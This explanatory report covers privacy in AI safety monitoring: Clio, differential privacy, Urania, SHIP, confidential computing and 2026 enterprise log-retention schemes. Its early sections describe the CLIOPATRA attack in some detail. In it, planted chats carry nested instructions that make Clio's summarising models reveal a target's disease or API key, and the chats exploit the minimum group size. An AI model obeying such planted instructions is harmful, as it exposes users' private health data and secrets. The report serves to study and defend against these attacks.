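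The attacker submits 49 chats, one fewer than Clio's minimum group size. The chats mention the target's known age, gender and symptom, so Clio is likely to group them with the target's chat. They also contain nested instructions for the first model to pass the text on unchanged and for the second to state the disease in the group's description. If the target's chat joins the group, the group has 50 chats and Clio publishes the description. Otherwise Clio drops the group, and the attacker knows not to trust a guess. The attacker can therefore use the minimum size, which is meant to protect the target, to check whether the attack has worked.

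Annamalai and colleagues tested copies of Clio built with four families of models. In the table's first column of results, the attacker could fall back on an educated guess. The last two columns count only answers the attacker took from a description.

| Models in the copy of Clio | Right disease, with guesses allowed | Targets with an answer from Clio | Those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
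| None (guess from age, gender and symptom) | 22% | – | – |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98% |

The paper's figure of "up to 65%" comes from the Qwen copy, although Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude. The comparable figure for the Claude copy is 17%, which is still a serious leak because the attacker can be confident of every answer. A separate figure for the Claude copy rose from 34% to 39% when another language model interpreted the descriptions.

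Larger samples make the attack harder because the planted chats are less likely to join the target's group. With five known symptoms, the attacker got confident answers for 26% of targets in the Claude copy when the sample had 1,000 chats, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. The last figure is only two of the 100 targets, so the true rate is uncertain.

Annamalai and colleagues left Clio's auditor out of the main tests, then gave it the 163 descriptions from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease. It rejected none and gave more than half of them the top privacy score. The reasons in its output were that the descriptions contained no names and that ages, genders and symptoms were common, but these reasons did not account for what such details reveal in combination. A person checking the descriptions might have noticed the strange groups, so Annamalai and colleagues also tried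 a disguised version of the attack, in which the description appears to concern a paper linking covid-19 to the disease. This version worked about as often as the open one against the Claude copy.

Revealing a disease may not break Clio's rules, since the instructions mention names and contact details but not illnesses. Annamalai and colleagues therefore also tried to extract API keys. They recovered 56 of 100 from the Claude copy, though each target chat included a request for the key to appear unchanged, which must have made this easier.

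### Anthropic's reply

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned whether the attack was realistic. It said it was exploring better filtering of sensitive details and tighter access to Clio. In its August appendix, Anthropic argues that an attacker could plant conversations, but that the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic publishes a study's dates only after the study ends, so the attacker wouldn't know when to act. The planted chats would also have to be selected in a random sample and get past human review.

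A rough calculation supports Anthropic's position on sampling. If a study selects one conversation in 1,000, the attacker would have to plant about 49,000 chats for 49 to be selected, and the target's chat would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selected. Even if the attack then worked 2% of the time, the chance of learning that person's disease would be about one in 50,000.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that people already send AI companies huge numbers of automated requests, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance. An attacker who knew the design would have less to guess, but the target would still have to be in the sample.

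Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the results of its pilot. In two weeks they could not identify any user, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project from distinctive phrases in the group's description. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially in response. The audit is good evidence that outsiders who only read the published descriptions would struggle to identify users. It did not test attacks that use planted conversations, because the specialists received groups that Clio had already made and could not add conversations to them.

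With larger groups, an attacker would have to plant more chats, but the method would still work. The danger is greater for a hospital whose doctors all know one another than for Anthropic. If the hospital summarised every conversation instead of a small sample, a curious colleague could plant 49 requests in an afternoon and be sure that the target's conversations were among those summarised.

### Less reading, but not much less storage

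Clio reduces the number of people who read conversations, but its first model still needs the raw text. A thief who broke in before or during a run could therefore take all of it. Anthropic excludes its trusted customers with zero data retention (ZDR) from Clio, so it learns nothing from Clio about misuse on their accounts.

An operator doesn't need to keep the text for long. The samples behind the 2024 paper covered one to three weeks, so a log with a 30-day retention window would have been enough. The operator could then delete the conversations and keep the group descriptions for years, to see whether complaints about wrong doses were becoming more common. It could even summarise each conversation when it ended and delete the text the same day. Similarly, Iscenko and colleagues report that the software in Google's study discarded the full text of each conversation after summarising it,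 though this applies to the study's copy and not necessarily to Google's original logs.

Deleting conversations early has the same drawback here as it does when an operator keeps only scores. If the hospital had stored only a summary of what each doctor wanted, it couldn't later find out how often the assistant opened the wrong chart, or check whether a surprising group came from a mistake in the summaries.

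### Returning to individual records

A group description, like a score, is rarely enough to justify action against anyone. In the spam case, Clio showed that many accounts were asking about the same topic, but that could also happen when a teacher assigns homework to a class, so Anthropic's staff had to investigate the accounts before banning them. Tamkin and colleagues write that Anthropic takes no automated action based only on Clio's groups, partly because innocent users may end up in a suspicious one.

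For a safety team, aggregation mainly helps to decide which conversations to read. Suppose 60 of the hospital's 5,000 monthly conversations concern wrong doses. A reviewer reading at random would have to open about 83 conversations to find each of these. A reviewer who opened the relevant group could read only the 60 and leave the other 4,940 closed. The hospital would still need the original text of the 60 and a link from the group to each entry, and Tomasz Wierzba's letter might be one of the 60.

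## Applying differential privacy and finding its limits

Clio's safeguards depend on minimum group sizes and on models following instructions, and planted conversations can defeat both. Differential privacy instead adds random noise to whatever the operator publishes, which gives a mathematical guarantee that holds even if an attacker planted most of the data. A hospital could use it to learn whether its assistant is suggesting more wrong doses than last year, but not to find the single doctor who is stealing records, because the guarantee limits how much the published results can reveal about any one person.

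### What ε and δ mean

Suppose M is a procedure, partly random, that turns a set of records into a report. Take any two sets of records, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible reports E,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. An outcome could be "the report gives a count above 20" or anything else someone might learn from the report.

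In *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (2015), Kearns, Roth and colleagues call e^ε the risk multiplier, because it limits how much a person's data can raise the probability of something bad happening to them. Another way to understand ε is to imagine a colleague who knows every conversation in the log except Dr Osei's, which they think has a 50% chance of being there. The table shows how sure the colleague could become after reading the report, if δ is zero.

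| ε | e^ε | The 50% can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

δ has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. With a million records and a δ of one in a million, an operator could publish one randomly chosen record in full and still satisfy the definition.

The operator also chooses what counts as a record. If each conversation is a record, the guarantee hides whether any one of Osei's conversations is in the log, but it protects Osei less with each additional conversation. For someone with ten conversations, the guarantee weakens from ε to 10ε. User-level privacy treats everything from one account as a single record, which is how most people would understand the guarantee.

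Even user-level privacy protects the doctor but not necessarily the patient. If five doctors discuss Tomasz Wierzba with the assistant, removing him from the log changes five users' records, so an ε of 1 for each doctor gives him only the weaker guarantee of an ε of 5.

### Adding noise to a weekly count

Suppose the hospital wants to publish the number of conversations each week in which the assistant suggested a wrong dose. The standard method, the Laplace mechanism, takes the true count and adds a random number x with probability density

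(ε/2Δ) × e^(−ε|x|/Δ)

Here Δ is the sensitivity, the most that one record can change the count. If the hospital counts at most one conversation per doctor, Δ is 1 at user level.

To check that this works, suppose the true count is 15 with Osei's conversation and 14 without it. The probability of publishing a number y is proportional to e^(−ε|y−15|) with the conversation and e^(−ε|y−14|) without it. The distances from y to the two counts differ by at most 1, so the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^ε.

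The noise exceeds t in either direction with probability e^(−εt/Δ). This probability is 5% when t is about 3Δ/ε, which gives the ranges below.

| ε | Most conversations counted per user | 95% of the noise lies within | A true count of 15 usually appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 12 to 18 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 30 | −15 to 45 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | −15 to 45 |

Only the first row is useful to a hospital with 15 wrong doses a week, but an error of 30 would hardly matter to a chatbot company with 15,000. Differential privacy therefore works best for large services and common problems. If three people a week asked a chatbot about nerve agents, the company couldn't be sure that anyone had, even with an ε of 1.

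The limit on conversations per user can also make the total too low. If the hospital counts one per doctor, a doctor who received ten answers with wrong doses in a week adds only one to the total.

### How repeated reports spend the budget

If staff could request the same count 100 times at an ε of 1, with fresh noise each time, the average would usually be within 0.3 of the true number, so the noise would no longer protect anyone. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the ε of each report, so 100 reports have a total ε of 100.

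With weekly reports, the total depends on the protected unit. Each conversation appears in only one week's count, so its total stays at 1 however long the reports continue. But Osei might have a relevant conversation every week, and after a year the user-level total would be 52. To keep it at 1, the hospital could use only 1/52 for each report, and the noise would range up to about 156 either way, ten times the true count. Four quarterly reports would keep the noise within 12, on counts that should be several times larger.

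Kearns and colleagues cite a tighter rule under which the total privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of reports, if a small δ is allowed. With a δ of one in a million, the rule starts to help only after about 110 reports. It wouldn't reduce the noise on a year of weekly counts, but would nearly halve it on a year of daily ones.

Once the hospital has published a noisy number, it can do anything with that number without using more of the privacy budget. For example, it can change a negative count to zero, plot a trend or give the figures to a language model to describe.

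### Urania

A count is useful only if the hospital already knows what to count. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that looks for the topics itself, as Clio does, but with a formal privacy guarantee.

As in Clio, software first summarises each conversation and converts the summary into numbers. This uses none of the privacy budget, because the software handles each conversation separately and publishes nothing.

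Next, a differentially private version of k-means finds the centres of groups of similar conversations. It outputs only the centres, with noise added, because a list of which conversation belongs to which group would reveal individual records. Urania then assigns each conversation to its nearest centre internally, adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups whose noisy size is too small.

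For each remaining group, a language model reads the summaries of a sample of conversations and picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Software counts how often each keyword comes up, adds noise to the counts and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. One conversation can affect five counts, so the noise has to be five times as wide as it would be if a conversation could affect only one.

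Finally, a model writes a title and a two-sentence description from the keywords alone, without access to the conversations, so this step adds no further privacy loss. An attacker who plants an instruction to reveal someone's disease can at most influence which words from the list rank highest.

The list needs protection too, because it could otherwise include a name that only one person typed. Liu and colleagues tried building it from public conversations, and also from the private ones, keeping only the private words that passed a noisy threshold. The total ε is the sum of the amounts used for the centres, the group sizes, the keyword counts and the list.

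A model that writes from a few words may also invent details. In a comparison system modelled on Urania, *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) tells the model not to invent examples, names, dates or places. An invented detail could send a safety team looking for a problem that doesn't exist, though it would not breach anyone's privacy.

### Testing Urania against a simpler Clio

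Anthropic has not published Clio's code, so Liu and colleagues wrote a simplified version without formal privacy guarantees and ran it and Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania also found. The ε totals below include 1 for the group sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

| Liu and colleagues' label | Total ε | Topics also found | Groups |
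|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% | About 3,700 |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% | About 3,300 |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% | – |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% | About 300 |
| No noise | – | 91% | – |

Even the "high privacy" setting has a risk multiplier of 148, and it misses 92% of the topics. Liu and colleagues mainly blame the private clustering, which finds fewer centres as the privacy budget shrinks and places some far from any conversation. They could not tell which topics disappear first, which a safety team would need to know because a new kind of misuse is likely to start as a small topic.

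Urania looks better on other measures. When a language model compared the two systems' descriptions of the same conversation, it rated Urania's better 62% to 70% of the time. However, when it scored them separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so both systems' descriptions were poor. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

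To test privacy, Liu and colleagues invented 100 conversations, one about a sensitive health matter. They ran each system 200 times, including the sensitive conversation in half of the runs, and tried to tell from the summaries whether it was there. The AUC was 0.53 for Urania at an ε of 21 and 0.58 for the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. With 200 runs, chance could easily produce the difference between the two. The test shows mainly that this attack was weak against both systems.

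The CLIOPATRA attack was much stronger. Annamalai and colleagues also tried it on a version of Urania under the conditions least favourable to the defence, using the possible diseases as the keyword list. The table shows how often the attacker's confident answers were right.

| Models used | Urania, ε = 25 | Urania, ε = 50 | Clio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 48% | 65% | 100% |
| Gemma | 15% | 71% | 100% |
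| LLaMA | 35% | 58% | 100% |
| Qwen | 51% | 100% | 100% |

At an ε of 25, the formal limit on what an attacker can learn is so loose that it guarantees practically nothing. The noise still helped a great deal, because it added unrelated diseases to the descriptions and the attacker could no longer tell which to believe. Annamalai and colleagues chose such large budgets for comparison with Clio's auditor and say that real deployments typically don't use them. The results suggest that the smaller budgets in Liu and colleagues' tests would protect people better than the formal limits imply, but a cleverer attack might come closer to those limits.

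### New results in 2026

Google has since used Urania on real conversations with its Gemini chatbot. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images, and nobody on the team looked at a prompt or an image. They report about 800 groups, such as people putting themselves in Brazil football shirts, with a total ε of at most 0.04 and a δ of zero.

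That budget is more than 100 times smaller than the smallest in the 2025 tests. It was probably workable partly because the groups were large. They averaged roughly 2,500 conversations, while a simple count at an ε of 0.04 has noise within about 75. Random sampling also strengthens the guarantee because most conversations never enter the analysis. For example, if each conversation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, an analysis with an ε of 3.7 for the sample would have an ε of about 0.04 for the whole log.

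The protected unit was a conversation, so the total for someone with 50 conversations is about 2. Tucker-Ray and colleagues also dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations, so their method would miss rare misuse, as Clio does. They found that even with millions of conversations, the noise prevented precise comparisons of the language people used in different categories.

SHIP, a newer Google method, starts from the questions analysts want answered. If the question is which tests doctors suggest for which symptoms, a language model lists the facts needed from each conversation. SHIP then creates up to three levels of categories for each fact, some found privately in the data and some proposed by a model. It publishes a synthetic table whose statistics resemble the real ones, so analysts can ask further questions without using more of the privacy budget.

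Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested SHIP on the public WildChat conversations, using questions about the whole collection. At an ε of 1, SHIP answered 63% correctly and Urania 6%. The comparison favours SHIP because Urania describes themes and wasn't designed to give exact figures, and because the reference answers used three levels of categories, as SHIP does. SHIP's accuracy also fell to 53% at an ε of 5, although a larger privacy budget should improve it, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

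When Chen and colleagues used SHIP to report the sequence of topics in each conversation, it produced too many short sequences and lost the long ones, even at an ε of 10. Common topics can combine into thousands of sequences, each shared by few people. Losing long sequences is a serious weakness for safety monitoring, because the evidence against an agent may lie in the order of many ordinary steps.

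### Provably private insights

Users of these systems still have to trust the operator to add the noise and not to read the text first. Google's "provably private insights" system combines differential privacy with confidential computing, which runs software in hardware-isolated memory that the machine's operator cannot read. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) reports that Google uses the system in Recorder, a phone app that transcribes speech.

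If a phone's owner has agreed to help improve the app, the phone encrypts some transcripts and uploads them with rules about which software may open them. A key service running in isolated memory gives the decryption keys only to that software. A small language model, Gemma 3 4B, then sorts each transcript into a topic such as "business meeting", and the software adds noise to the total for each topic. Google receives only the noisy totals. Anyone can inspect the code and check a public record of which versions may run.

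In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) explain how the system stops Google from exceeding the privacy budget. The rules attached to each upload fix ε, δ and the number of reports that may use that upload. The key service stores the record of past use together with the keys, so an operator who erased the record to reset the budget would also lose the keys needed to read the data.

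The system also sets a limit on how much each upload may contribute, which the hospital had to guess. It estimates a suitable limit from a random part of the uploads and makes the report from the rest, so no upload counts twice. The estimate needs its own noise. Cheu and colleagues imagine an attacker who surrounds one person's upload with 99 fake ones, arranged so that the limit depends only on the real one. Without noise, the limit would reveal whether the person's data included an embarrassing category.

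There is some doubt about whether the guarantee protects a user or a single upload. Lagzdin and Ramage report a user-level ε of 1 for the Recorder results, but Cheu and colleagues say the protected unit is a single upload. Both are true if each phone uploads only once for a given report. If a phone uploaded ten times, its owner's total ε could be 10. Cheu and colleagues planned to let the system combine several uploads from one user, so the user's protection would no longer depend on the upload schedule.

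The system also has practical limits. It doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as how long the software takes to run, and outsiders can't verify that Google deletes uploads on time. According to slides for a June 2026 talk, published by the computing association USENIX, the system can handle roughly 100,000 inputs per batch and still runs on ordinary processors instead of faster AI chips. A large chatbot would need far more capacity and probably a better model.

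Lagzdin and Ramage write that even if a developer asked a question designed to single out one user, the statistics would not reveal the answer. This makes the method difficult for a safety team to use, because the team could have every transcript checked by the model for whether the speaker was planning an attack, but would receive only a noisy total.

### Why a private monitor cannot pick out one offender

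No better design can avoid this. Suppose a monitor examines every account and outputs a list of those it flags, and the whole procedure is differentially private at user level. Let D be a log in which Osei's account is stealing records, and let D′ be the same log with ordinary requests in place of Osei's. Let E be the outcome "the list includes Osei". The definition then gives

Pr[flag if Osei is stealing] ≤ e^ε × Pr[flag if Osei is innocent] + δ

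The left side is the detection rate, and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate. With an ε of 1, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ, the monitor can catch at most 2.72 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%, of offenders.

This proof relies on a common version of the definition, used by Kearns and colleagues, in which D and D′ differ by a change to one person's data. Under the add-or-remove version, replacing Osei's data takes two steps, a removal and an addition, so the factor becomes e^(2ε) and the limit rises to 0.74%, which is hardly more useful.

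If 100 of a million accounts belong to offenders, the monitor at the 0.27% limit would flag about 1,000 innocent users and, on average, 0.27 offenders. Picking the same number of accounts at random would catch an average of about 0.1 offenders.

| ε | Highest possible detection rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 6.8 | 90% |

To catch 90% of offenders, the operator would need a risk multiplier of about 900 for everyone, including people who had done nothing wrong. A better classifier or a longer log would not change these limits, because the proof does not depend on how the monitor works. Combining several private reports would not change them either, because their privacy budgets add up and any analysis of the results stays within the total.

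Protecting each conversation instead of each user relaxes the limit on detection for people who write a lot. If an attacker's campaign spans 40 conversations, each with an ε of 0.1, the total ε is 4 and the highest possible detection rate is 5.5%. But a patient who has 40 conversations about an illness loses just as much protection.

Groups of accounts are easier to detect. If 50 accounts join a campaign, they raise the count for its topic by 50, which stands out from noise of 3. A private report could therefore have revealed something like the spam network that Clio found, provided the system was counting that topic. But it could not have named the accounts, so investigators would have had to open records outside the private system to identify them.

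An operator can run an ordinary classifier on the same conversations and flag any user. But differential privacy would then cover only the published statistics, so telling users that the monitoring itself was differentially private would be misleading.

### Protecting everyone except the targets

The proof fails if the definition no longer has to protect offenders. Kearns and colleagues divide the population into protected people and targets, such as terrorists or people with an infectious disease. The private data is each person's list of contacts. Their "protected differential privacy" requires that changing one protected person's contacts has little effect on the published list of targets. It does not cover changes to a target's contacts with other targets, or whether someone is a target.

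The search starts from one known target and investigates that person's contacts, then the contacts of each further target it finds. This stage needs no noise because it finds every target connected to the first through other targets, and protected people's contacts don't affect that result. When it finds no more targets this way, the algorithm scores the people not yet investigated on their closeness to the known targets, for example by the number of shared contacts. It adds Laplace noise to the scores and investigates people in order of noisy score until it finds a new target. If the search finds k separate groups of targets, it uses (k − 1)ε of the privacy budget in total, however many people it investigates.

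Kearns and colleagues tested this on a network of 235,710 film actors linked by shared films, and chose the targets by simulated spreading. When most targets belonged to one large group, the private search found almost as many as a search without noise, with a risk multiplier of about 1.17. The private search fell behind when the targets formed several medium-sized groups. When all the groups were small, both searches found few targets. The multiplier stayed below 2 throughout.

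An AI company could use a similar search to find networks of fraudulent accounts. It would start from an account it had already banned and treat shared payment details as contacts. The search would be less useful against someone working alone, because there would be no links to follow.

The definition also doesn't count being investigated as a privacy loss, though users may mind this intrusion most. Kearns and colleagues point out that investigating everyone would satisfy the definition perfectly, with an ε of zero, because the published list would not depend on anyone's contacts. They limit investigations through a separate budget, since investigations are costly and society may not accept background checks on everyone. At an AI company, an investigation would usually mean staff reading someone's conversations. The method also assumes that investigations always give the right answer. If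 a reviewer mistook a security student for an attacker, the student would be on the list with no privacy protection.

### Privacy definitions for anomalies

Other research looks for records that differ from the rest, without starting from a known target. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) calls outlier detection and privacy protection "intrinsically conflicting tasks". Its methods keep the standard guarantee but do not identify anyone. They report how many outliers there are, or which parts of the data contain the most. A hospital could learn that unusual night-time searches were increasing, but not who made them.

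*PCOR* (2021) deals with the context of an outlier, meaning the group in which a record looks unusual. For example, opening sixty charts in one night might be unusual for a neurologist but normal for an emergency doctor. Ordinary differential privacy could return a context in which the record isn't an outlier. *PCOR* has to relax the privacy definition to ensure that the answer is valid.

*DPOAD* (2022) gives up more privacy to make detection considerably more accurate. It is meant for organisations that send their data to an outside analyst to look for anomalies. The organisation first sends noisy versions of the data, the analyst scores how abnormal each record looks, and the organisation uses those scores to adjust the noise. Over several rounds, this reduces privacy for abnormal records while preserving it for normal ones.

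The weakness for safety monitoring is that an abnormal record need not involve wrongdoing. A thief who opens a few charts each day may look like any other doctor, while a patient with Huntington's disease in a small town is statistically unusual. Such a scheme could therefore stop protecting Tomasz Wierzba's privacy before it stopped protecting the thief's.

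## Letting software read the records while staff cannot

A differentially private monitor can't identify individual offenders, so a provider that wants to catch them has to let a person or program read identifiable records. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began offering business customers systems in which software reads the records and the provider's staff do not. The software sends out a short safety signal, such as a category and a severity, without the underlying text. A program at an AI company might then read Tomasz Wierzba's diagnosis without any employee there seeing it.

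### From the 30-day rule to customer-held logs

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping every prompt and output of Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 for 30 days, so that its software could look for patterns across requests. The rule covered every route to the models, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Consumers noticed no difference because Anthropic already stored their chats. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the rule overrode existing agreements with businesses that had zero data retention (ZDR). Those businesses could keep ZDR only by staying with older models.

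Some customers, including the ARC Prize Foundation, refused to use Fable 5. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів* that the policy angered companies with sensitive data. Anthropic later discussed the problem with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. Most understood why retention helped detection, but a company that lets another supplier hold its data may have to notify all its own customers and amend their contracts. Strict rules also govern who may see legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports, so companies that handle them wanted their own staff to check any flagged text.

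OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. Its software would look for patterns across a customer's requests while the text stayed on infrastructure the customer controlled. Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research, interviewed for CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said that at the time Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the investigation to the customer.

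About two weeks later, Anthropic moved most of the way to OpenAI's position. On 1 September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) together with Fable 5.1. Anthropic said EFS could protect customers as well as ZDR does while still letting the company police misuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* explained that Anthropic would still monitor the traffic, but customers could store it themselves. The security chief of Wells Fargo, one of the banks Anthropic consulted, said the bank would keep custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection".

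Neither system has reached every customer who might want it. OpenAI began introducing Private Safety Processing in phases on 22 September. Anthropic had hoped to make EFS broadly available in the autumn but was still introducing it in phases in late November. Its application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, warns that applying doesn't guarantee access.

CX Today's September report that Anthropic had dropped its retention requirement was true only for some customers. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention is still the default for six models, including Fable 5.2, which Anthropic added on 9 November. Eligible businesses can use the Fable models with ZDR until EFS is ready for them, but generally only in internal applications, and Anthropic can withdraw the offer.

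This temporary offer fits poorly with Anthropic's argument, in the same September announcement, that effective detection requires storing data for a meaningful period. Anthropic may have judged that a bank's employees pose little risk, or it may not have wanted to lose the bank as a customer. Either way, it is going several months without a log of these customers' text.

### One request in three systems

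Suppose the hospital's assistant runs on one of these models, and Dr Osei asks it for Tomasz's discharge letter. The table shows what would happen to the request under Anthropic's 30-day rule and under the two newer systems.

| | 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | ZDR with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for storing it | The hospital used a covered model | Apparently the same | A classifier referred the exchange, or a sampling rule selected it |
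| Location of the record | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google if the hospital uses their services | The hospital's own cloud account, if it chooses | The hospital's own Amazon or Microsoft storage |
| Keys | Anthropic's; the hospital may add its own | The hospital's, if it chooses | OpenAI's, plus the hospital's if it chooses |
| Reader | Anthropic's software | Anthropic's software, over a rolling window | OpenAI's software |
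| Signal | A flag to Anthropic | A flag to the hospital | Category and severity to OpenAI; full alert to the hospital |
| Review | A few approved Anthropic staff | The hospital's staff | The hospital's staff |
| Appeal | Anthropic can check the text it holds | No procedure announced | The hospital chooses what to show OpenAI |

*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective, summarises the storage details in OpenAI's implementation guide for its system. When OpenAI's software selects an exchange, it encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage with a 30-day expiry date. The customer must not set its storage to delete the records earlier. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is.

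EFS has three options: customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers have to opt in to each separately. A hospital that chose only customer-owned storage might therefore own the log while Anthropic's reviewers still read flagged letters.

Osei's request would probably leave no record in OpenAI's system unless the sampling rule selected it. This is good for Tomasz, but it could make slow attacks harder to detect. In the earlier example, an attacker sends 40 slightly unusual requests. If the classifier refers none of them and the sampling rule keeps 1% of all requests, the chance of storing even one is 33%. The chance of storing two or more, the fewest that could show a pattern, is only 6%. If the classifier refers half of the requests, the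 20 stored ones give a combined factor of about 190, compared with 36,000 for all 40.

The 1% figure is invented, and OpenAI could avoid much of the loss by keeping a score for every request and the text of only a few. Still, a customer comparing the two systems should ask each company what share of past requests its monitor can review.

### Four arrangements with similar names

OpenAI normally keeps API customers' prompts and responses in its abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. With OpenAI's approval, customers can choose Zero Data Retention (ZDR) or a looser setting called Modified Abuse Monitoring. Both keep text out of those logs, but Modified Abuse Monitoring still lets customers use features that save responses. Even with ZDR, OpenAI may cache the numbers a model computes from a prompt, in encrypted form, for up to 24 hours.

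Private Safety Processing exists in two versions, and a third arrangement, Safety Retention, allows staff to read text.

| Arrangement | Where OpenAI's system stores text for monitoring | Can OpenAI's staff read it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR alone | Nowhere | No | Customer, with OpenAI's approval |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Customer's storage | No | Customer, with OpenAI's approval |
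| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted | Only if the law requires it | OpenAI, after written notice |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI | Yes, if a classifier flags it | OpenAI, after written notice |

The exception for possible child sexual abuse images applies to the first three arrangements.

OpenAI can impose Safety Retention only because of severe risks, but its documentation sets no such condition for Private Retention. A hospital with ZDR could therefore receive a letter saying that OpenAI will now keep some of the hospital's text if it uses a particular model. OpenAI used to call Private Retention "Eyes Off", which was more informative because OpenAI has the text but its staff don't look at it. A court could order OpenAI to preserve or produce that text, as happened with ChatGPT's logs in New York.

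A customer should also ask whose keys protect the Private Retention logs. In August OpenAI described an option to store text on its own infrastructure under keys the customer controls. According to the documentation, the Private Retention logs are encrypted, but OpenAI's service for customer-managed keys covers application state, such as saved responses, which is a different kind of data.

### Keys the customer can withdraw

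A customer-managed key is an encryption key that the customer controls and can withdraw, so the provider cannot decrypt stored data on its own. An OpenAI overview of key management describes a common method that uses two layers of keys.

OpenAI generates a data key and encrypts the text with it. It sends the data key to the customer's key service, run for example by Amazon or Microsoft, and the service encrypts it with a master key that OpenAI never sees. OpenAI stores the encrypted data key and has to ask the service to decrypt it whenever it needs to read the text. If the customer withdraws OpenAI's permission, the service rejects its requests and the stored text becomes unreadable.

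Withdrawing permission may not take effect instantly, because providers keep unlocked keys for a while to avoid the delay of asking the key service about every record. OpenAI's *EKM technical FAQ* gives one hour as the period for keeping decryption keys, so text could probably remain readable for up to an hour after the hospital withdraws permission.

While the permission lasts, the provider's software can decrypt any record, as it must to monitor them. The key doesn't limit what the software does with Tomasz's letter after decrypting it. The hospital's key service logs each request, but a provider that has kept an unlocked key can read many records without making another request. For this reason, Anthropic's *Access Transparency* warns customers that the key service's log doesn't show every time a person reads something.

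The customer can also lose control of some records. If Anthropic confirms severely harmful content that it needs for an investigation, it can encrypt a copy with a key the customer doesn't control. This prevents a customer under investigation from destroying the evidence by withdrawing their own key. Anthropic notifies the customer each time it does this, but the customer can't revoke Anthropic's access to the copy.

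### Proving which software is running

Confidential computing, which Google uses for its Recorder statistics, addresses part of this problem. The hardware isolates the software's memory and provides a signed proof of which code is running there. Checking this proof is called attestation.

In a typical design, the processor computes a hash of the software as it loads. Changing even one line of the program produces a completely different hash. The processor signs the hash with a secret key built into the chip. A key service releases the decryption key for the hospital's records only after checking that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hash matches an approved version of the monitor. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes the same procedure for protecting a developer's model, which the software can decrypt only after the check succeeds.

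If an employee altered the monitor so that it also copied Tomasz's letter to another file, the hash would change and the key service would not release the key. But attestation would not detect a problem if the approved version already copied letters. Somebody has to read and approve the code, and do so again after every change. Tetali lists software updates among the open challenges for such systems. If OpenAI changed its classifiers every week to keep up with new attacks, a customer would have to approve 52 versions a year or trust someone else to approve them. Publishing the classifiers would make this easier but also help attackers avoid them. An outside auditor could instead inspect them in confidence.

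Large models run on graphics processors and other accelerators, so protecting the main processor isn't enough. An Anthropic white paper on confidential inference discusses two solutions. The accelerator can have its own built-in protection, or the system can connect an ordinary accelerator to a protected area on the main processor.

Apple, Google and Meta already run services built this way, commonly called *private AI clouds*. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* supports them but argues that they protect people less than end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient can read a message. Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, the companies that operate the network and the abuse monitoring.

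OpenAI's version, Private Inference, keeps prompts and responses encrypted inside attested hardware while the model processes them. OpenAI introduced it on 29 September as the companion to Private Safety Processing and began testing it with a small group of customers on 25 November. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company is building up the computing capacity it needs and has given no date for general release. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not set a price.

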